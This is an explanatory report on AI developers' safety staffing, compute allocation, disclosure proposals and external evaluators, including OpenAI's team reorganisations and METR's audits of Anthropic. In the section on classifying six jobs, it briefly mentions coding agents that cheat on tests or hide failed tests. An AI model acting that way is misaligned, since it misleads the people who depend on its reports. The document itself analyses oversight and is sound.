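Applying Anthropic's 6 percent to these companies would be guesswork. They differ in how many safety researchers they employ, how much they spend on new models and what they would count as safety work. Missing figures aren't evidence of a low share. A company may keep its allocation secret to protect its research plans, or it may not have sorted its workloads by purpose.

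## How many people work on safety at AI developers?

Safety staff make up a few percent of the workforce at the leading AI developers, as far as outsiders can tell. The broadest recent count, from March 2026, found about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. Such counts depend heavily on who is counted as safety staff. Two figures for OpenAI, published six months apart, are 15 people and about 200.

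### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers, based partly on a survey. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked how many full-time technical staff worked on each company's safety research teams. It told companies to count each person once, under their main team, and asked them to separate immediate product safety, such as blocking misuse, from longer-term research, such as studying how models work internally.

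Five companies returned the survey, but only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number. It reported "10+" technical staff in its Safety Center, which works on product safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic named teams for alignment science, interpretability, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safeguards, and said there were more. Meta named two teams. Google DeepMind has no published answer to this question.

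xAI didn't return the survey. The Index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there and gave the company an F overall. That finding rests on public material collected up to June 3, 2026, so xAI could have had safety staff it never mentioned. But it passed up an easy chance to name them, and the finding fits other reports that its safety team had two or three people.

### Outside counts

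In September 2025, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that AI safety employed about 600 full-time equivalents worldwide in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy. Anthropic had 40 of the technical researchers, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, together about 15 percent of the technical field.

The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made "an intuitive guess" for each organisation. The count covers teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, so it leaves out people who do such work only some of the time. Readers thought the count was too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that all of the author's revisions to past years' estimates had been upward, and suggested that the current total might be 50 to 100 percent higher, which would mean 135 to 180 technical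 safety researchers at the four companies instead of 90.

The figure of 373 is a rough estimate from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), by Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, attributes about 200 of the safety staff to OpenAI and two or three to xAI. It adds that the column doesn't define a safety role. A count that includes alignment research, red teaming, content moderation and policy will be much higher than a count of researchers alone.

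| Developer | Date | Safety staff | Who counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2025 | 40 | Full-time technical researchers | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | 30 | Full-time technical researchers | Same |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | 15 | Full-time technical researchers | Same |
| Meta | September 2025 | 5 | Full-time technical researchers | Same |
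| OpenAI | March 2026 | About 200 | Safety roles, undefined | Olson, according to Mentat |
| xAI | March 2026 | 2 or 3 | Safety team | Mentat |
| Z.ai | First half of 2026 | 10 or more | Technical staff in product safety | Future of Life Institute |

OpenAI is unlikely to have hired 185 safety researchers in six months, so most of the difference between its two figures probably comes from different definitions. Leike's 2023 estimate of more than a hundred people in practical alignment work at the company also used a broad definition.

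Two of these figures can be compared with total staff at a similar date. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in late March 2026, according to an organisation chart by Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy (2026), in *OpenAI*. Olson's figure of 200 people would be about 4.4 percent of that total.

The same count gives only an upper limit for Anthropic. Excluding OpenAI and xAI leaves about 170 of the 373 people, split between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic had about 2,000 employees in early February (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*). If all 170 worked there, they would be 8.5 percent of its staff. If 40 of them worked at Google DeepMind, the other 130 would be 6.5 percent of Anthropic's staff.

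In 2023, OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February to 770 later in the year, and Anthropic grew from 85 to 300, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. By early 2026, OpenAI had nearly six times those 770 employees, and Anthropic had nearly seven times those 300. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found that the number of technical safety researchers worldwide was growing by 21 percent a year, or a factor of about 1.6 over two and a half years. If a developer's safety research had grown only at that pace while its workforce grew sixfold, safety researchers' share of the workforce would have fallen to about a quarter of its earlier level. The leading developers may well have hired safety researchers faster than the field as a whole, but they would have needed to grow their safety teams about sixfold to keep the share constant.

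### Departures and reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI lost many of its long-term safety researchers in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there until that April, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and only about 16 were left by August. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder, and several researchers from the Superalignment team. Kokotajlo said the exits weren't coordinated and described people "individually giving up".

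OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record but gave no staff numbers. Kokotajlo's figures are one former employee's estimate, and he had left before some of the departures. A year later, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* attributed 15 researchers to OpenAI, which fits his figures.

Thirty people would have been about 4 percent of OpenAI's 770 employees in 2023. Olson's count gives nearly the same percentage for March 2026, but it includes all kinds of safety roles. If both figures are roughly right, the share of staff working on the long-term problem has fallen substantially.

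A departure from one company isn't always a loss to the field. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that Schulman went to Anthropic. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models.

OpenAI has also repeatedly moved its safety staff between teams. It dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 and closed its AGI Readiness team that October, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had split up its Mission Alignment team and transferred the team's seven employees. That team promoted OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so closing it probably had little effect on alignment research.

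In March 2026, Altman gave up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams to concentrate on raising money, supply chains and data centres, according to Palazzolo and Efrati in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*. In July, OpenAI put the safety teams under Mia Glaese and gave her the new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis.

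Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued in a memo that safety work should be integrated with the development of new models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026), critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less power to delay a product.

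The same disagreement came up weeks later over Preparedness. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in other teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said the research leaders for each risk all reported to Jain. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that both accounts describe the same division of work. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on AI that improves itself, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

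Supporters of this kind of change can point out that a central safety team's warnings are easy to ignore, and that the people who write its assessments may work far from the people who build the models. A cyber specialist who works alongside the engineers can find a problem while it is still easy to fix. But specialists spread across teams may each see only part of a risk, and each may depend on a manager who wants to release the product.

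OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, days after the reported change to Preparedness, so the new structure didn't prevent the company from acting on a serious risk. But the company hasn't said who made the decision to restrict Astra, and critical cyber capabilities easily get executives' attention. A less certain risk that threatened an important launch would be a harder test of the new structure.

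Who makes the final decision may matter more than where safety teams sit within the company. The Future of Life Institute's Index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the risks of new models. While leaders have that power, they can overrule even a separate safety team.

Headcount is not a good measure of the effect of reorganisations. OpenAI could transfer every member of a safety team without changing its number of safety staff, as long as they continued the same work. Departures lower the number, and they continued in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, former Mission Alignment head Joshua Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. Four senior people are about 2 percent of a safety staff of 200, but losing them could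 do more damage than that percentage suggests.

### The safety share of published research

Publications offer another way to estimate how much of a developer's research concerns safety. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic blog posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. He gave each title to a Gemini model, which estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. An item counted as safety research if its probability of safety rounded up to one. He then fitted a trend line to each company's results.

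The share of Anthropic's posts that were about safety fell clearly over time, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it equal with OpenAI. He also noted that the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly overlapped. OpenAI's 59 posts average only about six a year, so classifying two of them differently could change a typical year's share by more than 30 percentage points.

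Readers of Finke's LessWrong post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found more serious problems. He had left out Anthropic's alignment blog, and Anthropic publishes much of its safety research only there. The omission makes Anthropic's safety share look too low, and it could explain part of the decline if Anthropic moved more posts to the blog over time. Finke agreed that a second version should include it.

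Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini language models, which adds to the total and lowers its safety share. A company that did the same safety research but had no science division would have a much higher share.

The third objection applies to every company. Developers publish safety research fairly freely but rarely reveal what makes their best language models more capable. Finke had expected successful capability research to be published after about six months. A reader replied that the leading developers hardly ever share it, so no one can answer the question from public data.

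For example, suppose a developer publishes half of its 100 safety projects and 5 percent of its 400 capability projects. Readers see 50 safety papers and 20 capability papers, so safety appears to be 71 percent of the developer's research when it is actually 20 percent. If the developer then starts to publicise its products and publishes 20 percent of its capability projects, safety's apparent share drops to 38 percent, even though nobody has changed what they work on. Finke suggests that something like this may have happened at Anthropic as the teams behind products such as Claude Code became more vocal.

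The study also gives a short post the same weight as a year's work by 30 people. Finke proposes using preprints instead and weighting them by the number of authors. That would bring the measure closer to staff time, but it would still miss unpublished work.

### Why headcount and compute can give different pictures

Safety's share of all staff is hard to compare with its share of research compute, because OpenAI's 4,500 employees include salespeople, lawyers and accountants, who use almost no research compute. If half of the staff did technical work (an invented figure), including all 200 safety staff, safety would make up 8.9 percent of technical staff, compared with 4.4 percent of all staff.

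Researchers also differ in how much compute they use. If a fraction h of researchers work on safety, and each uses k times as much compute as a capabilities researcher, safety's share of research compute is hk/(hk + 1 − h). The table uses this formula to show what Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent would imply about its research staff.

| Compute per safety researcher, relative to a capability researcher | Safety's share of researchers, if it uses 6% of research compute |
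|---|---|
| Twice as much | 3% |
| The same | 6% |
| Half | 11% |
| A quarter | 20% |
| A tenth | 39% |

The same compute share could therefore come from a small safety staff running large experiments or a large staff running small ones. The calculation attributes all research compute to individual researchers, including the final training runs that hundreds of people share.

Monitoring can use a lot of compute but few staff, because a few engineers can build a system that checks millions of model actions. Counting OpenAI's monitors as safety work could greatly raise safety's share of its compute while adding only a few people to its safety headcount.

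Superalignment was the reverse case. Anyone who had judged OpenAI's effort by the size of that team would have missed its shortage of compute.

Safety's share of staff and its share of compute can also diverge over time, because developers have been adding compute faster than people. Suppose a company doubles both its safety staff and its capability staff in a year while its research compute quadruples. Safety's share of staff stays the same. Its share of compute also stays the same if every researcher gets twice as much. But if all the new compute goes to capability work, safety's share of compute falls from, say, 6 percent to 1.5 percent.

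A count of safety staff by main team would probably also leave out the engineers who build reinforcement learning environments, even though they can affect a model's values as much as anyone on an alignment team. AI agents now do some of the research, and they are included in compute figures but not in headcounts.

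## What counts as safety work, and can outsiders check the figures?

In November 2026, two pairs of researchers proposed rules for sorting an AI developer's compute into capability work and everything else. Both pairs want to slow AI progress by limiting capability work, so they designed their rules to catch as much of it as possible. A developer that adopted either pair's rules would probably report a lower safety share than under its own definition. Neither California's AI law nor the EU's code of practice requires developers to publish a safety share, and outside evaluators have only recently gained access to the kind of internal records they would need to check one.

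### Two rules for sorting work

Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, count any compute that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also makes models safer. That covers experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support any of these. They call the remaining research "non-capabilities" and define it as research with minimal side effects on capabilities.

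The two definitions leave unclear how to classify a project that helps capabilities very slightly, since its effect is both positive and minimal. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to write, but they argue that the exact line matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute it has classified as something else.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) start with the requirements a definition must meet. Cutting the compute that counts as capability work should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies adjust or reframe their work in response. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even when they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

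Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all of these conditions. But Westover and Sheffield think exceptions may be worth the added complexity, because exceptions let companies use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because outside access to models spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They therefore exclude "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" from capability work. If experts found these exceptions too hard to apply, they would consider dropping one or both.

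They would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI. This makes sense for a limit on capability compute, because a company loses some freedom if some of its safety work counts against the limit, but it may not slow down at all if it can leave out capability work.

The same preference makes the rule a poor measure of how much a developer does for safety, because its errors are mostly in one direction. Westover and Sheffield say their definition isn't meant as a perfect test of whether an activity improves capabilities. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible, so repairing a faulty reinforcement learning environment would hardly count under their rule, although Kaplan links such faults to some recent alignment incidents.

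Work that falls outside capabilities isn't always safety work. Dean and Larsen's non-capabilities category covers whatever research is left over, so it can include work unrelated to safety. Westover and Sheffield give narrow safety activities a separate category, but they also leave narrow product development out of the capability total. If a developer spends compute adapting its model to a bank's customer service system, Westover and Sheffield might count that as narrow product development. That would raise the non-capabilities share without making any model safer.

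Work that advances both safety and capability also matters to proposals that would fix a safety share in advance. Gan compares such rules in an economic model of an AI company. Under the rules he tested, committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability. An agreement would therefore need some way to distinguish such work from work that advances only safety.

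### Six jobs under both rules

Suppose a developer uses 100 million GPU-hours for research. Everyone would call 84 million of those hours capability research, and the developer counts the other 16 million, spread across six jobs, as safety. The table applies the general principles of the two rules to these six jobs. The amounts are invented, and experts could reasonably classify some of the jobs differently.

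| Job | Million GPU-hours | Under Westover and Sheffield | Under Dean and Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpfulness | 3 | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Honesty training, in a separate run | 2 | Narrow safety | Capabilities |
| Interpretability research on a finished model | 2 | Narrow safety | Non-capabilities |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 2 | Narrow safety | Non-capabilities |
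| Monitoring of reinforcement learning runs | 4 | Narrow safety | Non-capabilities |
| Reward model used for coding | 3 | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Safety share of research compute | 16% by the developer's count | 10% | 8% |

RLHF for helpfulness counts as capability work under both rules because it makes a model more useful. A developer could reasonably call it alignment, since it teaches the model to do what people ask, which Pachocki would call goal alignment. If the training only adjusted the tone of the answers, it might count as narrow product development, but it still wouldn't be safety work.

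Honesty training is the work that the two rules are most likely to classify differently. A coding agent that admits a test has failed is more trustworthy than one that hides it, and also more useful to programmers. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, that added usefulness is enough for the training to count as capability work. Westover and Sheffield's exception could cover the training if the developer trains honesty separately, on examples chosen for that purpose.

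Developers often don't train safety separately. Kaplan describes a single reinforcement learning stage in which models learn both to write code and to be honest and harmless. If the developer moved its honesty training into a run on coding tasks, the run as a whole would improve capabilities, so the safety share under Westover and Sheffield's rule would probably fall from 10 to 8 percent, even though the model might learn just as much honesty as before.

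Interpretability research on a finished model is easier to classify, as long as it only helps people understand the model. But its findings can suggest better ways to train. If the developer used them to make its next model more capable, the share under Dean and Larsen's rule would fall from 8 to 6 percent, because the research would then have a positive effect on capabilities. Someone classifying the work at the time might not know this, because a finding can become useful for training a year later.

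Whether a test for dangerous capabilities counts as safety work depends on what the developer does with the results. Dean and Larsen treat evaluations as part of internal inference, meaning compute used to run models for the company's own purposes, and they split that category by its effect on capabilities. Checking before release whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon has little effect on capabilities. Running a biology test hundreds of times to find out which training method produces the model that is best at biology is capability research, even if the questions are the same.

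Monitoring is the largest of the six jobs. Dean and Larsen's example disclosure lists monitors that check for misuse separately from research. If the developer also listed its monitoring of training runs separately and excluded it from the safety share, that share would be 6 percent under Westover and Sheffield's rule and 4 percent under Dean and Larsen's.

The reward model for coding is capability work under both rules. The developer counts it as safety work because it also penalises programs that cheat on their tests. That penalty may well improve the trained model's values, but the training is mainly meant to improve its code.

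Depending on these choices, the safety share of the same 100 million GPU-hours ranges from 16 percent to 2 percent, with the lower figure counting only tests for dangerous capabilities. If the developer doubled its honesty training from 2 to 4 million GPU-hours, the increase would count as capability work under Dean and Larsen's rule.

A developer could avoid much of this by reporting mixed work separately. In the example, 8 million GPU-hours went to safety work with little effect on capabilities, 5 million to mixed work (RLHF for helpfulness and honesty training), and 87 million to capability research. Someone designing a limit on capability work could then include the mixed work, for a total of 92 percent, while someone interested in safety could report safety's share as 8 to 13 percent.

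### How a verified disclosure would work

Dean and Larsen want developers to publish what they call Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development needs something like these disclosures. Even a rule that only requires safeguards, such as monitoring, is hard to enforce if regulators can't tell whether a company has switched them off on some of its chips.

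The company would begin by logging every workload in a database. Dean and Larsen want the log to include basic details such as GPU-hours, plus information specific to each kind of work. For a research job, it would include a named owner, the code and datasets, and a link to any AI agent that started the job. For customer use, it would show whether the results feed into training. It would include conversation text only where the company keeps it, since some customers' contracts don't allow the company to do so.

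Each monitoring job would link to the workload it checks, so an auditor could calculate the monitoring overhead for each kind of work. OpenAI has published only a rough average of 20 percent for this overhead and says it varies substantially between workloads.

Next, the company would convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, such as the work an Nvidia H100 does in an hour. Suppose a developer uses older chips for 60 million hours and newer ones for 20 million, and its safety researchers use 6 million hours, all on the older chips. Their share is 7.5 percent of the raw GPU-hours. If a newer chip does three times as much work per hour as an older one, the total is equivalent to 120 million older-chip hours, and the safety share falls to 5 percent. If it does four times as much, the share is 4.3 percent.

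The right ratio for comparing chips can depend on the task, because a new chip may be a bigger improvement for generating text than for training. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the ratios they use. Published ratios would have been useful in the dispute over OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly worked on the company's oldest hardware.

The company would then classify the workloads, using AI for some and people for the rest. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical breakdown, capabilities research takes 64 percent of all compute and other research takes 4 percent.

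Customer use that feeds into training takes another 2 percent and counts towards capabilities, which brings the capabilities total to 66 percent. Because a conversation with a customer can be both a sale and a source of training data, the log has to record whether it was later used for training.

Each published disclosure would give the totals, the method, an error estimate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as non-capabilities research, selected at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

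Such a sample can reveal large mistakes. If a tenth of the compute in that category belonged elsewhere, 30 independent draws would include at least one misclassified project about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96). If only 2 percent belonged elsewhere, the chance would be about 45 percent. Both figures assume that readers could recognise a misclassified project from a short description, which would often be hard when a project helps both safety and capabilities.

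Lifland says an independent auditor checking the disclosure would have to verify that the compute it can see is allocated as claimed, and that the company isn't using other compute that the auditor can't see. The second task requires a reliable inventory of the company's chips, including those it rents from cloud providers. He would prefer the results to be public but considers verification more important, so a company could in principle prove its figures to an auditor or government without revealing them to competitors.

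The scheme's main weakness is misclassification. Dean and Larsen themselves argue that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies had strong incentives to mislead. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, an auditor could easily confirm a cut in capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent, but the error would be larger than the 4 percent that goes to other research in their example. The scheme may therefore be much better at verifying a large cut in capability work than a small safety share.

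Dean and Larsen published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they say they aren't very confident in any given detail. Their strongest argument for the scheme may be its effect inside companies. They expect that if a false disclosure could bring serious penalties, the chief executive and board would have their own staff check the numbers. A developer that has never sorted its workloads by purpose would have to start doing so.

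### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires the largest developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It doesn't set a minimum size for their safety teams or require them to disclose how much compute, money or staff they use for this work.

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories commit to giving the people responsible for managing systemic risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute. The code sets no minimum share and leaves companies a lot of room to judge what is "appropriate". Signatories also don't have to publish the amounts.

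OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to meet both sets of requirements. It covers risks from cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes the company's tests, incident response, security measures and who is responsible for managing risk. It describes OpenAI's approach to allocating security resources as risk-based, which explains how the company sets priorities but not how much it spends.

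Dean and Larsen suggest adding compute disclosures to the SB 53 frameworks as a first step, because they want misreporting to be punishable. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer is following its framework. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. They therefore want the disclosures to move to financial reports or to new regulation with stronger penalties as soon as possible.

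Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the recent state laws that make companies publish their safety practices, but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of frontier development. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. If the law gave them access to compute records, they could do much of the checking that Dean and Larsen have in mind.

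### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has started to bring in such evaluators voluntarily, as it planned in September 2026 when it published its estimate of the safety share. It said they would come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the first team of independent evaluators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic says it can't publish some information, such as information about compute and training, because it is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to examine the confidential information themselves and publish their evidence and conclusions.

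According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

METR's earlier work shows that outside review can find faults. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

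In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

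That assessment concerned how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but a check of the safety share would probably face the same problem. Readers might learn that METR agreed with a figure without seeing the list of projects behind it. That would still be useful because METR could confirm the total, the period and the rules for sorting work while keeping the number of GPU-hours confidential. But the evaluators would need to publish their classification rule, since the result depends heavily on it, as the six jobs above show.

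Redactions matter more when the evidence is ambiguous, because outsiders who can't see it can't form their own view. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Work that mixes safety and capability would raise similar questions of judgement.

Anthropic could also end the access, since no law requires it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the company only sometimes does the right thing when that goes against its own interests. This is a reason not to rely on a voluntary arrangement for long, although his criticism isn't specific to the evaluators.

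Other companies have made a weaker promise. Anthropic says that companies signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge by hiring an auditor to test its models for dangerous capabilities, without showing the auditor how it divides its compute.

OpenAI has called for mandatory tracking of progress toward self-improving AI. Such tracking could help governments see that capabilities were advancing too quickly, but it wouldn't reveal the safety share unless it also covered how developers use their compute. Pretraining loss, which Pachocki has proposed as one basis for common limits, wouldn't reveal that share either. As Kaplan notes, it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage, so two models with identical losses could have received very different amounts of value training.

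## How does automated research change the split?

AI agents now do a growing part of the research at the leading developers, and running them takes compute. Until recently, developers hired people to think of ideas and write code, and used compute to test the results. In automated research, agents do most of the work under human direction, so a safety team's share of compute limits how much labour it has as well as how many experiments it can run.

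By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was already using more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. These figures use customer prices, so OpenAI's own costs are probably lower. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same change, in which writing code and running an experiment now take almost no human time but still use compute.

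### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. When Claude leads a task, it does most of the work from high-level instructions and people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it.

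IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report, explains how Anthropic got the number. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI had done, so the result depends on Claude's judgement of its own role. If Anthropic measured February and July the same way, a systematic error in those ratings would distort the rise between them less than the July level.

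EconoTimes reported that AI-driven work used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute during July 13–20. That is less than half of the 26 percent, but the two figures cover different months, and Claude's role was growing fast. If both had applied to the same week, AI-led work would have used about two fifths as much compute per unit of work as the rest. One possible explanation is that people still directed the largest training runs.

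OpenAI measures how long its agents run. Before June 2026, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

An agent-workday isn't equivalent to a person's workday, though. An agent can spend hours on a wrong approach, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities and judge the results, so the ratio shows how much agent labour the company uses but is a poor guide to how much research that labour produces.

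### Labour and compute in one formula

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has proposed a simple formula for how labour and compute combine. It appears in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and its usual form is

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Progress here means the rate at which a developer finds better algorithms and training methods. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both researchers and compute doubles the rate. Doubling only one raises it by less, because progress requires researchers to come up with ideas and compute to test them.

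If labour rises fourfold and compute stays the same, progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Greenblatt chose a factor of four because of a poll Anthropic ran in March 2026. The median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Greenblatt's own guess was that they produced about 1.55 times as much, which would speed up progress by 27 percent.

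In this formula, four times the labour means that every employee does everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Hiring three more people for each employee would help less, because they would have to coordinate and some tasks can't start until others finish. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays therefore can't be used directly in the formula.

The exponents are also uncertain. Greenblatt considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse. With compute fixed, quadrupling labour would make research 2.6 times as fast in the first case and 1.5 times as fast in the second. He also thinks better algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. If research went 2.1 times as fast, AI as a whole would therefore advance about 1.75 times as fast.

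### When only capability research gets more compute

Applying the formula separately to capability and safety research shows the effect of a gap in compute between them. In this hypothetical example, safety research starts with 6 percent of research compute, the share Anthropic estimated for its own work, and agents make both groups of researchers four times as fast.

| Group | Labour | Research compute | Rate of progress |
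|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research, compute unchanged | 4× | 1× | 2.1× |
| Capability research, compute doubled | 4× | 2× | 2.9× |
| Capability research, compute quadrupled | 4× | 4× | 4× |
| Safety research, compute unchanged | 4× | 1× | 2.1× |
| Safety research with no agents and no new compute | 1× | 1× | 1× |

If capability research gets four times the compute and safety research gets none of the increase, safety's share falls from 6 to 1.6 percent. Safety research still moves twice as fast as before, so the people doing it might feel that it is going well, even though it has lost almost half its speed relative to capability research.

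Safety research may depend less on compute than capability research does. If the exponents were 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for compute, quadrupling labour alone would make safety research 3 times as fast, and the gap would be smaller. Greenblatt made the formula for capability progress and didn't fit it to safety work, so the example illustrates a mechanism and isn't a forecast.

The example also assumes that running the agents takes none of a team's compute. If each team has to run them on its own compute, the size of its staff matters less. Suppose a fifth of a developer's researchers work on safety but use 6 percent of the research compute. The formula gives safety about 12 percent of the combined research effort, because its larger share of the people partly makes up for its small share of the compute. If agents running on each team's own compute then replace nearly all human labour, safety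 has 6 percent of both the labour and the experiments. Its share of the combined effort therefore falls to 6 percent, without any layoffs or change in how compute is divided between teams.

A small safety team has been able to do a lot with little compute as long as its main resource was people. Headcounts become a worse guide to effort as agents take over the work. A developer could double its safety staff but add little to its safety research if the new staff had no compute to run agents.

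### How much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI?

The best outside evidence on how much agents speed up research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

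Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

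*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, though it thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. If progress sped up from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80 percent because of Anthropic's redactions.

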